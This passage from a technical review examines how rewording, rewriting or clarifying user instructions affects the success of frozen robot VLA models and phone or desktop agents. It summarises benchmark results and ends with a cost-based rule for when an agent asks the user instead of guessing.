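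Watts and Cui repeated the study with π0.5 on 20 held-out LIBERO tasks, using ten natural phrasings of each and Gemini as the rewriter. On the ten tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning suites, success rose from 93.6% to 97.8%, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. Success on the ten unfamiliar tasks did not change.

One substitution may account for most of this rise. Changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" gained 45 points on roughly nine of the 200 phrases, or about 405 points in total. A rise of 4.2 points across 100 phrases on familiar tasks totals 420. Changing "dish" to "plate" gained 24 points where it applied, and the other repairs added 2 or 3 points each, so some rewrites probably did harm elsewhere. A developer whose robot has trouble with only a few known words could first try a plain substitution table, which needs no model call.

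### What the best wording could achieve

Watts and Cui searched for the best phrase for each task to see how much wording alone could help. In each of three rounds, a VLM wrote 16 rephrasings, which the researchers scored in simulation. After the first round, the VLM used the earlier scores to write the next 16. The researchers then retested the winning phrase, including on object layouts not used to choose it, to check that it hadn't won by luck.

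With the standard wording, π0 did 21 points better on tasks whose nouns all appeared in its training language than on tasks with unfamiliar nouns. The gap shrank to 3 points when each task was given its best wording. Watts and Cui conclude that much of what looks like a failure to generalise comes from phrasing.

This conclusion fits π0 much better than π0.5. With the standard wording, π0.5 succeeded on 97% of runs on familiar tasks and 52% on unfamiliar ones. The best wording raised these rates to 99% and 66%, which narrowed the gap only from 45 percentage points to 33. Even for π0, the comparison covers only five familiar and seven unfamiliar tasks.

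*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many failures on unfamiliar tasks have causes other than the wording of the instruction. The researchers labelled every LIBERO task that π0.5 and another VLA failed in a suite unfamiliar to both, and found four kinds of failure. A correcting sentence could fix only one kind, in which the robot reaches the right target but moves too far or pushes too hard. In the other three, the robot lacks a target or a plan. This evidence is indirect, because their method converts a person's sentence into an adjustment to the robot's movements and does not test rewording.

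The search also cannot replace a module, because scoring 48 phrases at 36 runs each takes 1,728 runs for a single task, and the winning phrase may be useless for the next one. Two other methods have a similar limitation. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that learns by trial which prompts steer a fixed robot model through a task, and *VLA Grounder* (2026) trains a translator that issues one command per run, using success as its reward. According to Watts and Cui, both learn through interaction with each task, so what they learn does not carry over to new ones. The rulebook's main advantage is that the robot can apply it to a task it has never attempted.

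### Delay, and the alternative of checking every step

The rewriter adds a delay once, before the robot moves. Writing the reasoning takes about 2.5 seconds, and applying the rules then takes about 10 seconds with Claude, 17 with Gemini, and 1 to 2 with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that Watts and Cui ran locally. The total is about 12.5 seconds for Claude, 19.5 for Gemini and 4 for Qwen. Qwen's gains were close to the others', and the highest of the three on people's phrases. Its shorter delay therefore makes it the best choice of the three for a household robot, which may get urgent requests such as turning off the stove.

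Another approach tries many phrasings and chooses among the resulting actions as the robot works. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CoVer, a system in which a VLM prepares a set of rephrasings before the robot starts. At each step, the VLA proposes several actions for each rephrasing, a separate verifier scores how well each action fits the instruction and the scene, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. Watts and Cui ran CoVer with eight rephrasings and five actions for each, giving 40 candidates per step.

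| Phrases | No module | Rephrasing without the rulebook | CoVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted | 24.5% | 24.3% | 21.6% |
| Model's natural phrases | 26.0% | 28.8% | 22.8% |
| Benchmark's standard wording | 36.1% | 30.5% | 26.4% |

CoVer did worse than no module on all three sets. This contradicts Kwok and colleagues, who report that CoVer gained 22% on familiar SIMPLER tasks and 13% on unfamiliar ones compared with training the VLA further on the same data. They also report a gain of 45 points on a physical robot, but Watts and Cui did not use a physical robot.

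The cause of the disagreement is unclear. Watts and Cui reproduced CoVer's published baseline with the verifier switched off, and changing how they counted success did not alter the ranking. However, they built most of their SIMPLER tasks themselves, and the verifier may do worse on them. Their result is a good reason to test a verifier on one's own tasks before using 40 candidates at every step, but it doesn't show that verification fails in general.

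Rewriting the instruction as the robot works can also help. In simulation, Jeong and colleagues compared their module, which rewrites the command at every step, with a version that learned a single fixed rewrite for the whole task. The fixed rewrite reached 71.3% success, and rewriting at every step reached 75.0%. A developer would need to weigh that 3.7-point gain against a model call at every replan.

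Watts and Cui tested their rules only in simulation, but other teams have seen rewording help on physical robots. A module from Jeong and colleagues raised the cube-sorting success rate of MolmoAct2, a frozen VLA, from 40% to 77% over 30 trials. *Think Only When Needed* (2026) raised a frozen π0.5's successes from 79 to 118 out of 150 by changing only the instruction. These modules work differently from Watts and Cui's rules, so their results don't show that the rules would also help on physical robots.

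### Personal references such as "my cup"

Some instructions are clear to the user but contain a reference that the VLA can't resolve, such as "my cup" in "Bring my cup" when there are three cups on the table. Replacing "cup" with a synonym won't help, because the missing information is which cup belongs to the user.

Lee, Mo and Han (2026), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, change both the instruction and the image so that a frozen VLA can follow a request for "my cup". The user first supplies about five photos of the cup. When the user makes a request, the system finds the cups in the camera image, picks the one that best matches the photos, and lays a transparent red tint over it. A simple template then replaces "my cup" with "the red cup". The system keeps the tint on the same cup as the robot moves.

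Lee and colleagues tested each half of the method separately in simulation. The table shows success rates on two robots.

| | Google Robot | WidowX |
|---|---|---|
| Tint and rewritten instruction | 62.7% | 83.5% |
| Rewritten instruction only | 15.8% | 18.8% |
| Tint only | 7.3% | 5.2% |

Using only the tint or only the rewritten instruction may be worse than using neither. Without the tint, the rewritten instruction may refer to a red cup that does not exist. Any module that looks at the scene could make a similar mistake, for example by adding a colour it misread. On the four WidowX tasks, the same VLA averaged about 22% with the user's original instruction and no tint. Describing the object in detail, as in "a cylindrical cup with a tapered base" and pink and white stripes, left that average about the same.

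The full method also worked on a physical robot arm. Success rose from 30% to 80% when the robot had to point out the right object, and from 19% to 59% when it had to pick up the object and place it. The method adds a small delay of about 0.26 seconds at the start and 0.02 seconds per step, on top of the 0.2 seconds the VLA needs for each step.

The template recognises only phrases of the form "my cup". When Lee and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o-mini, the system could also handle requests such as "the one I used earlier". The language model identified the intended object at least 94% of the time, and task success stayed about the same.

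### A planner that restates the task

A module can also break a task into steps, so that "put the dishes in the rack" begins with "pick up the yellow dish from the desk". In *See Less, Specify More*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) use a VLM as a planner that writes an instruction for the current step, which their system adds to the user's original instruction. Unlike the other methods in this section, theirs requires changes to the VLA. They fine-tuned π0.5 to follow the paired instructions and used a learned filter to make it rely on a limited part of each image.

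One study compared several versions on two LIBERO suites with altered objects, positions, wording or tasks. Every task in the goal suite has the same scene, so the robot depends on the instruction to know what to do.

| Text given to the VLA | Image filter | Goal suite | Object suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | No | 57.8% | 53.3% |
| Planner's text only | No | 37.8% | 70.4% |
| Both | No | 37.9% | 62.1% |
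| Original instruction | Yes | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Planner's text only | Yes | 35.0% | 71.9% |
| Both | Yes | 70.1% | 73.1% |

Replacing the original instruction with the planner's text lowered the score by 20 points on the goal suite but raised it by 17 on the object suite. Wu and colleagues conclude that keeping the original instruction is better than replacing it. Their figures support this only when the image filter is on. Without the filter, using both texts was no better than replacement on the goal suite and was worse on the object suite.

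On eight tasks with two physical robots, the full system completed 79.0% of the steps on average, compared with 54.2% for a π0.5 fine-tuned on the same robots' data. Each task had only six or ten trials, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the planner's text from that of the image filter. A developer with a frozen VLA shouldn't expect the same gain from adding a planner. The planner can also choose the wrong next step, and Wu and colleagues warn that the robot will then usually follow the mistaken instruction instead of recovering by itself.

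## When to leave the instruction alone or retrain the agent instead

Changing an instruction can make a working robot fail. *Think Only When Needed* describes a system that retrieves text from past demonstrations to help OpenVLA-OFT, a frozen VLA. When the researchers simply appended this text to the instruction, mean success in simulation fell from 92.47% to 3.00%. A developer can instead leave the instruction unchanged or retrain the VLA to cope with more wordings. As in the previous section, the evidence comes from VLAs given acceptable tasks, mostly in simulation.

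### Why appended text made the robot fail

The researchers ran the robot from the same 500 starting states with different prompts to check whether misleading content in the retrieved text had caused the failures.

| Text given to the VLA | Successes out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 499 |
| Short rewritten instruction | 497 |
| Short rewrite naming the wrong object | 497 |
| Short rewrite naming the wrong target | 496 |
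| Original with relevant text appended | 0 |
| Original with meaningless text of the same length appended | 0 |

Relevant and meaningless additions failed equally, which suggests that the prompt's form caused the failures, not its content. The researchers call this prompt-form collapse. They suggest that fine-tuning fitted the VLA to one instruction format with nothing after it. Extra text changes the prompt's length, the positions of its parts and the point where the instruction ends. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it directly.

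In the wrong-object row, the robot received the wrong object's name and still moved the right object, so it wasn't using the name to choose. It could probably infer the task from the image in these scenes. The test therefore shows that an unfamiliar format can stop the robot, but it doesn't show whether useful content would help a robot that depends on its instructions.

Appended text does not always reduce success this much. In scenes with altered positions or objects, appending five retrieved plans lowered the same VLA's success only from 85.8% to 74.2% and from 93.9% to 79.4%. It is unclear why the drop was so much smaller there.

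In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five VLAs in SIMPLER while a VLM monitored the robot. When the VLM appended advice only after detecting a failure, success rates changed by −4 to +2 percentage points. When it appended an instruction at every check, they fell by 12 to 17 points. In a separate test, the researchers reran failed attempts with a written correction. Three general-purpose VLAs recovered 12.8% of the failures with the correction and 11.8% with a version that reversed its advice, so they made little use of the content.

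*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found a related pattern inside robot models. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence changed the predicted actions more than swapping in the name of another visible object did.

### A rule that rewrites or restores the original

The system in *Think Only When Needed* avoids the collapse by never appending text. It searches 48 stored demonstrations for the five whose descriptions best match the user's instruction. A parser extracts the object and target from each, and the system ranks the five by how well these match the object and target in the instruction. It checks the top candidate, and the next one if the first fails. A candidate fails if either its object or its target shares no word with the corresponding one in the instruction.

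If a candidate passes, the system fills in a fixed template: "put the", then the object, the relation and the target. For example, "Place the black bowl on the plate." becomes "put the black bowl on the plate". If neither candidate passes, the VLA receives the user's exact original text, with no message about the rejection. In the notation of the first section, with c for the template's output,

x′ = c if a candidate passes, and x′ = x otherwise.

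The system makes this choice once, before the robot moves.

In an audit of 900 runs, the rewriting module restored the exact original instruction in all 525 runs where it did not rewrite, and its 375 rewrites all kept the object, relation and target. In another audit, 60 of 1,000 rewrites changed at least one of these. Those changes did not lower success, but they could make a robot that relies on its instructions go to the wrong object. Checking whether the original and the rewrite share a word is a weak test, since "black bowl" and "white bowl" would pass.

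The stored demonstrations may be unnecessary. In the 500-state test, filling the template from the user's instruction alone produced the same prompts as using the retrieved text. A developer could try the template without retrieval first.

The researchers tested the full system on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with seven kinds of disturbance, such as different lighting, camera angles and wording. Over 10,030 episodes per method, success rose from 69.5% to 73.1%, a gain of 3.6 points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.5). Success rose most on altered wording, by 6.5 points, and rose by 6.0 points on changes to the robot itself. The researchers have not yet traced which rewrites produced the gains.

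The same system produced the physical-arm gain mentioned earlier, raising the success rate from 52.7% to 78.7% over 150 trials per method. Success rose by at least 22 percentage points in each of three scenes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, every trial used the same instruction, to stand a white object upright in a green tray, so the trials give little evidence of how often the rule would choose a helpful rewrite for other tasks.

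### Predicting when a rewrite will help

The rule checks whether a rewrite seems to match the user's task, but not whether it will improve the robot's performance. On 36 held-out groups of test conditions, the original instructions gave 91.81% success, and rewriting every time lowered this by about 1.5 percentage points. A learned gate, which decides whether to allow each rewrite, allowed rewrites in only two groups and matched the original success rate. A gate based on the form of the prompt allowed rewrites in 32 groups and also scored about 1.5 points below the original. No gate did better than leaving the instructions alone, and the researchers call this the main unsolved problem.

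The template can also delete information that the robot needs. On instructions involving drawers, cabinets and relative locations, the robot succeeded in 20 of 30 runs with the original wording and in none after the template removed those details.

Jeong and colleagues had more success with their module's predictor, which they trained on measured changes in success. To set its threshold, they collect calibration cases in which the module's commands lowered success, and choose a value that 90% of those cases score below. With ψ for the predictor and q for the threshold, the module acts only if

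ψ(x, I₀) ≥ q.

About 10% of the calibration cases that went badly score above q. In simulation, with q as the threshold, the module still intervened in 9% of such cases, down from 39%. Task success was 70.9% when the module always intervened, 75.0% with the predictor and a threshold of zero, and 76.0% with the stricter threshold. Most of the gain in task success therefore came from adding the predictor. The 10% limit holds only if new tasks resemble the calibration cases, and labelling those cases takes many robot runs.

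The robot's starting success rate is some guide to whether to intervene. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a learned prompt made of numerical vectors instead of words helped a frozen π0.5 where the robot nearly always failed, but hurt where it was already competent. This isn't a dependable rule for rewording, though, because Watts and Cui's rules helped π0.5 on the familiar tasks it was already good at.

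### Why combining several wordings did not help

A developer who can't tell which wording is best might try several and combine the results. Language models often answer more accurately when a program samples several answers and keeps the most common one. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tried the equivalent for VLAs by giving the model several paraphrases of the instruction at each step and carrying out the proposed action closest to all the others.

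Their main tests used OpenVLA, an older open VLA. Its developers had fine-tuned a separate copy for each group of ten LIBERO tasks, with one fixed instruction per task. The table shows success on LIBERO-Spatial, whose tasks differ mainly in where a bowl starts. Each row covers 250 episodes.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Training sentence | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Consensus of three paraphrases | 53.2% |
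| The paraphrase with the most confident action | 57.6% |
| Consensus of four samples from one paraphrase | 58.0% |
| Consensus of three paraphrases and the training sentence | 68.8% |

Adding three paraphrases to the training sentence lowered success by 16.8 points compared with using that sentence alone. A deployed module usually wouldn't know the training sentence, so the consensus of three paraphrases is the more realistic case. Success in that case was 32.4 points lower than with the training sentence alone.

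Li and colleagues explain this by separating two kinds of error. Suppose the correct action is a*, and paraphrase k produces

Aₖ = a* + bₖ + εₖ,

where bₖ is a systematic error caused by the wording and εₖ is random error with a mean of zero. If the random errors are independent, averaging K actions gives an expected squared error of

‖average of the bₖ‖² + (1/K²) × the sum of the expected ‖εₖ‖².

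Using more paraphrases reduces the random part of the error. It reduces the systematic part only if the paraphrases push the robot in different directions, and here they apparently share much of their error. The consensus method selects one action instead of averaging, but it selects from the same flawed actions. In a measurement on OpenVLA-OFT, combining four wordings also took about three times as long per step as using one.

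### Training on paraphrases

Li and colleagues got much better results by training OpenVLA further on the same demonstrations, with each instruction replaced by one of 210 paraphrases of the ten tasks. The training took about an hour. A control copy received the same extra training with the original instructions.

| Version of OpenVLA | Training sentence | Paraphrases | New paraphrases, in a more conversational style |
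|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Extra training, original sentences | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Extra training, paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

Training on varied wording changed the effect of a paraphrase from −38.0 points to +2.0. In the control, which had the extra training without the varied wording, the effect was still −32.0, so the benefit came from the varied wording and not from the extra training. A second training run gave similar results. The model still depended on its instruction, since it succeeded only 2.8% of the time when given another task's instruction.

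The gain was smaller for OpenVLA-OFT, which paraphrasing had hurt less. On LIBERO-Goal, training on paraphrases raised its success on paraphrases from 89.6% to 96.8% but lowered its success on the training sentences from 100% to 96.8%. Success on the training sentences fell by a similar amount in the control, so the extra training itself probably caused the drop.

*CoTinyVLA* (2026) gives further evidence for training on varied wording. Training this small VLA without paraphrases lowered its score by 12.3 points on LIBERO-Plus tests with altered wording but did not change its scores on the six other kinds of disturbance.

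A language model wrote all of Li and colleagues' paraphrases, and one of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 used in testing changed the task. Leaving those out did not materially change the measured effect of rewording. People's own requests would still be a better test. A robot with thousands of tasks would also need far more paraphrases than one with ten.

### Where the instruction's meaning is lost

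Retraining seems to work because the VLA often keeps enough information to identify the task but uses it badly. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared the actions each model produced for paraphrased instructions with its actions for the standard wording of ten tasks in the same scene. The closest match was the correct task 94% of the time for π0.5, 68% for VLA-Adapter and 52% for SmolVLA, against 10% by chance.

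They then examined VLA-Adapter, which passes a language model's output to a separate action module. While the robot followed a paraphrase, they replaced the language features entering the module's last block with features from the standard instruction, and success rose from 60% to 96%. This shows that a correction can work at that point, but the replacement features also supplied the correct task, so the result doesn't prove that the paraphrase's own features contained enough information.

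Using eight tasks, Yin and Zhang identified 32 directions in the features that separated standard instructions from paraphrases. Removing those directions on two other tasks roughly halved the difference in the robot's actions, while removing random directions had almost no effect. In 20 simulated runs, success rose from 55% to 90%. The features therefore still contained the task information after paraphrasing, and the action module was reacting to wording changes it should have ignored.

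This helps explain why both rewriting and retraining can work. A good rewrite changes the features back to ones the action module handles well, while training on paraphrases teaches the module to handle a wider range. However, the location of the problem varies between models. Replacing features at the best single layer corrected 96.8% of the difference in actions in VLA-Adapter, but only 10.5% in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5.

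Yin and Zhang's own remedy is to add a frozen text encoder that processes the instruction without the image, and to train a new action module to use its output. On paraphrased LIBERO tasks, this raised success from 46.8% to 70.9% for VLA-Adapter and from 4.5% to 49.1% for SmolVLA. For π0.5, which already handled paraphrases well, success rose only from 73.6% to 75.6%. They present their approach as an alternative to resource-intensive training on more phrasings, but for a small set of tasks that training can take little compute. Li and colleagues used 2,000 training steps on one GPU, while the new module for VLA-Adapter took 50,000 steps on eight.

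### Why rule-based rewriting can still work

These failures are consistent with the gains from Watts and Cui's rules. Li and colleagues combined paraphrases without knowing which ones suited the VLA, whereas Watts and Cui learned which wordings worked from thousands of scored phrasings. Their module also replaces the instruction with another short command, so it avoids the format change that stopped OpenVLA-OFT from working.

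The models were also trained differently. OpenVLA had learned one sentence per task, so almost any paraphrase was unfamiliar and an hour of training could recover nearly all the lost success. Watts and Cui used a π0 that had already trained on rephrasings, which they estimate had raised its success on naturally phrased requests by a relative 20%. Their rules raised success further, so rewriting and retraining can complement each other.

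The benchmark also affects the result, because the task is clear from some scenes without any instruction. Li and colleagues measured this by giving each VLA the instruction for a different task and checking whether it still completed the original one.

| VLA and group of tasks | Correct sentence | Another task's sentence | Effect of a paraphrase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Object | 87.6% | 1.2% | −15.6 |
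| OpenVLA, Goal | 76.0% | 0.0% | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 98.0% | 96.4% | −1.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 100.0% | 0.0% | −10.4 |
| π0.5, Object | 98.0% | 32.0% | +1.0 |
| π0.5, Goal | 97.2% | 0.0% | −7.2 |

OpenVLA-OFT barely needs its instruction for the Object tasks, so testing on them could not show whether a rewrite had made the instruction clearer. The Goal tasks are a better test because they all share one scene.

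None of these studies compares rule-based rewriting with paraphrase training on the same VLA. Jeong and colleagues came closest by training their module and fine-tuning the VLA on the same successful runs. The module did as well with 10 runs per task as the fine-tuned VLA did with 50, and it did better in unfamiliar scenes. But they did not train the VLA on paraphrases, so their results don't show which method is better for wording problems.

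### Choosing what to do

A developer can decide with a few tests on the frozen agent:

1. **Check whether wording is the problem.** Run the same tasks with the standard wording, with real users' wording and with another task's instruction. If the wrong instruction works as well as the right one, choose scenes that allow several tasks. If users' wording works as well as the standard wording, leave the instructions alone.

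2. **Check whether the robot has the skill.** If it also fails with the standard wording, try a few dozen phrasings on a sample of tasks. If none helps, the robot probably needs new demonstrations, and neither rewriting nor training on paraphrases is likely to fix it.

3. **Retrain if possible.** If the developer can change the weights and has the original demonstrations, training on paraphrases is the best first choice for a small set of tasks. Compare it with a control that gets the same extra training on the original sentences. Then check that success with the standard wording has not fallen and that the robot still fails when given the wrong instruction.

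4. **Otherwise, rewrite by replacement.** If the weights must stay frozen, use short commands in a form that the VLA handles well, and keep every object, location and relation. Don't append explanations unless the VLA's training included them. If the robot has a fixed list of tasks, the module can simply choose the closest known instruction. For a longer or open-ended list, learn rules from scored phrasings.

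5. **Keep an exact fallback.** Compare three versions on new tasks: never rewriting, always rewriting, and rewriting only when a gate allows it. Use the gate only if it does better than both of the others. When it rejects a rewrite, the agent should receive the user's original text with nothing added.

Replacing each ordinary paraphrase with the closest known instruction would give OpenVLA a success rate of about 74% on LIBERO-Spatial, according to a rough estimate from Li and colleagues' data. Its success rate was 47.6% without a module and 83.6% after retraining. The estimate assumes that OpenVLA would succeed 85.6% of the time with the correct training sentence and 2.4% with a wrong one. Matching short sequences of letters found the correct sentence for 85.7% of ordinary paraphrases and 75.7% of heavily restructured ones, but Li and colleagues did not run the robot with this method.

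The value of rewriting also depends on how many users already phrase their requests well. In Watts and Cui's tests, rephrasing without the rulebook raised success by 2.8 points on a model's natural phrases but lowered it by 5.6 points on the standard wording. If p is the share of requests that already use the standard wording, the average change is

2.8(1 − p) − 5.6p,

which is negative when p is more than one third. The standard-wording figure comes from only twelve phrases, so the exact break-even point is uncertain. But if most users choose from a menu of tested commands, this kind of rephrasing would probably make the robot worse.

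## Handling missing information: infer it or ask the user

A rewriting module can turn "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it" into "turn up the volume", because the user has already said everything the agent needs. It can't do the same for "order a hamburger meal", because only the user knows which burger and drink they want, so it has to guess, look the answer up or ask the user. The evidence in this section comes from phone, desktop and text-only agents, not robots.

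### Requests that only need rewording

*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang et al., 2026) collected 249 phone requests from 28 people in China aged 59 to 84, without showing them any sample commands. In 19% of the requests, the user described a problem instead of naming an action (indirect speech). The phone agent AutoGLM treated "the sound is too small" as a question rather than a request to change the volume.

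The researchers then replaced 100 of the instructions with short, direct versions that kept the same goal. They checked every rewrite and revised one in ten. The table shows how many tasks two agents completed before and after.

| Type of request | Tasks | AutoGLM | Qwen3-VL-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already clear | 18 | 5 → 9 | 3 → 7 |
| Hesitations and self-corrections | 12 | 5 → 7 | 0 → 5 |
| Indirect speech | 19 | 6 → 12 | 5 → 9 |
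| References such as "this number" | 13 | 5 → 10 | 5 → 7 |
| Missing detail | 38 | 16 → 23 | 10 → 18 |
| All | 100 | 37 → 61 | 23 → 46 |

The overall gains are unlikely to be due to chance (95% intervals of 14 to 34 points for AutoGLM and 12 to 34 for Qwen). AutoGLM's success on indirect speech doubled, but both agents also completed four more of the requests that were already clear. Short, direct wording therefore seems to help in general, though the groups are too small to show where it helps most.

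The gains on requests with a missing detail are surprising, since rewording can't supply a fact that the user left out. Zhan and colleagues had removed requests whose ambiguity nobody could resolve, so a sensible guess may have been enough for the rest. The rewrites may also have filled in some details. The test didn't let agents ask questions, so it doesn't show whether asking would have worked better.

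A module can find some missing facts without asking the user. If it sees the screen, it can replace "this number" in "Add this number to the blacklist" with the number itself. The user's past behaviour can also help. In one test in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a text agent sees which flights a user chose in five earlier rounds and predicts the next choice. The agent can ask about the user's preferences before it predicts.

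### When the agent can't know the answer

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, tested phone agents on 240 tasks in 25 apps, with instructions at four levels of clarity.

| Level | What the user provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Every requirement and the steps to follow | Names the meal, a medium Coke Zero and no ice, and says which menus to open |
| Standard | Every requirement but no steps | Names the meal, a medium Coke Zero and no ice |
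| Incomplete | The main item but not all the options | "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app" |
| Ambiguous | Only a general goal | "Order a hamburger meal" |

A simulated user, run by GPT-5, knew the full order and answered questions at the two lower levels.

AutoGLM, whose software gave it no way to ask the user questions, completed 65.2% of the Detailed tasks and none of the Ambiguous ones. Fairy, which can ask, was worse at carrying out detailed instructions, completing 66.7% of the key steps compared with AutoGLM's 81.3%. But it completed 26.2% of the Incomplete tasks and had a higher success rate across all four levels, at 40.4% compared with 35.4%. The two agents differ in many other ways, so Sun and colleagues also switched off asking in Fairy and reran the Incomplete tasks it had solved, all of which it then failed.

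These results probably exaggerate how often guessing fails in ordinary use. To stop agents from succeeding by luck, Sun and colleagues set every detail that an instruction might omit to something other than the app's default. If the app selects Coke, the simulated user wants Coke Zero. Many real users would be happy with the default.

Guessing worked much better in *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of computer-use agents that also receive first-person images. Four agents succeeded in 78 of 112 runs on tasks designed to require asking the user a question. Reviewers checked whether each agent had enough information when it chose an item. In 18 of its 21 successes, the agent running on Gemini had not resolved the ambiguity and picked the right item without grounds for preferring it. A developer who counts only completed tasks would not detect these guesses.

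An agent that can ask the user questions may not do so. Qwen3-VL-8B could ask questions in *AmbiBench*, but by the benchmark's measure it obtained only 2.4% of the missing information, while Fairy obtained 17.7%. Computer-use agents also proceed despite ambiguity in the BLIND-ACT benchmark.

A module that runs only once per task may also miss a necessary question, since the choice of drink may not appear until the agent opens the meal's page. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents given underspecified tasks, recommends asking before an action that depends on an unresolved requirement. For an order, that could mean asking just before the agent adds the meal to the basket. A module that runs only once would have to anticipate the question or leave it to the agent.

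### How much the missing details are worth

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how agents perform when instructions include the details that determine success. They took 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark, and replaced each instruction with a clarified version. The table gives repeated-run success, the share of tasks an agent completed in all three runs. The last two rows are for agents that could retry a failed run up to five times.

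| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instruction | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only that the run failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Clarifying the instruction raised repeated-run success by 12 points for GPT-5 and 6 for Claude. Kimi's 2.5-point rise could be due to chance, although its average number of successes per task increased significantly.

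GPT-5 wrote these clarifications after reading the code that grades each task, which a deployed module would not have. It was instructed to add whatever the grader checked that the user had not mentioned. In one task, the user wants to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet. The clarified version supplied the address of his Google Scholar profile, the six columns to fill and the rule for choosing a top paper, and success rose from 0% to 100%. A module could look up some of this, such as the column headings, but not which choice of paper the grader accepts. The gains therefore show roughly how much the missing information helps, not what rewriting can achieve without it.

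The feedback in the last row has the same weakness. The simulated user knew what the grader expected, and once told Claude the exact name of a system setting to change, which few real users could do. In two more realistic cases, one short question would have clarified what the user wanted. When the instruction was to make Times New Roman "the default font", GPT-5 changed the font for the open document, but the user wanted it for all future documents. Kimi added a comment to a slide when the user wanted a speaker note.

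### Teaching an agent when to ask

In *Navi-plus*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught screen agents to ask for missing information by adding an ASK action alongside clicking and typing. They took recorded phone and web tasks, had language models remove one fact from each instruction, and generated a question and answer that would restore it. They then fine-tuned two small VLMs on this data, so the method changes the agent's weights.

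On the phone tasks, removing the fact lowered one agent's success rate on individual steps from 67.6% to 59.6%, and training the agent to ask raised it back to 67.2%. The other agent's rate fell from 55.4% to 51.3% and recovered to 55.1%.

However, the agents seem to have often failed to ask when they needed to. About 94% of their questions came at an acceptable time, but their F1 score, which also counts missed questions, was about 0.6. If Cheng and colleagues used the usual definitions, the agents asked in fewer than half of the cases where they should have. The test replays recorded screens, so later steps may have given the agent the recorded answer even if it hadn't asked. That would explain why success recovered despite the missed questions. Success could be lower in a live test.

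An agent trained to copy recorded questions learns what a question looks like, but not whether the answer will help. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains directly on whether the answer helps. If two flights have the same airline but different arrival times, asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user without helping to choose a flight, while asking about a deadline could settle the choice.

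CLEAT works with text agents and simulated users. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal, the training program runs the agent several times. In some runs it first asks a chosen question, z, and receives the answer. In the others the agent carries on as it normally would. If h is the conversation so far, the value of the question is

g(h, z) = average score after asking z − average score after carrying on.

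A small controller learns to predict g. In use, it picks the question with the highest predicted g and asks it only if that prediction is above zero. The same runs also train the agent to use the answers.

Huang and colleagues separately measured how often the agent asks the user for clarification and how often its decision to ask or proceed is right. On IN3, a test that mixes vague and complete instructions, an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B asked the user for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones. Its decision was right for 83.95% of all instructions, up from 65.74% before training.

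The distinction matters because an agent can raise its asking rate by asking every time. In a hypothetical test with 60 vague and 40 complete instructions, such an agent would ask for clarification on all the vague ones, an asking rate of 100%, but only 60% of its decisions would be right. An agent that asked for clarification on 51 of the vague instructions and left 34 of the complete ones alone would have a lower asking rate, 85%, but would be right 85% of the time. Developers should report both figures for a module that asks questions.

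Most of CLEAT's gain comes from training the agent, so it is less useful for an agent whose weights are frozen. On a travel-planning test, Qwen3-4B scored 26.7% before training and 63.7% with the full method. The trained agent still scored 59.5% without the controller's advice on what to ask. Huang and colleagues also tried a method that does not change the weights and asks a question when the model predicts a large enough benefit. It raised the travel score to 49.2% but lowered the score on a game of twenty questions from 49.1% to 39.0%.

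Part of the training taught the agent to understand the user's answers. In one run, a simulated user said they wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent copied this phrase into its flight search, which made the search invalid. The trained agent found flights with a single airline. A module in front of a frozen agent could do this by rewording the user's answer as well as the original request.

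### A rule for asking or guessing

Let p be the probability that the module's best guess is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c the cost of interrupting the user. If the user's answer will settle the matter, the module should ask when

p × L > c.

If a chance p′ of error remains after the user answers, the condition becomes (p − p′) × L > c. A question the user is unlikely to understand is therefore worth less, even when the stakes are high.

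This is a simple case of the method in *Value of Information*. Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate how likely each possible user goal is, simulate the user's answers to several closed questions, and calculate how much each answer would improve the final choice. The agent asks the best question if its expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking it. In tests on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a related quantity, expected regret, to model when people ask instead of acting.

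The table applies the rule to two requests. The costs and probabilities are invented, and an interruption costs the user 20 seconds.

| | Reversible: set the default font | Irreversible: delete "the old version" of a report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guess is wrong | 40% | 2% |
| Cost of a wrong guess | 40 seconds to change it | 3 hours of lost work |
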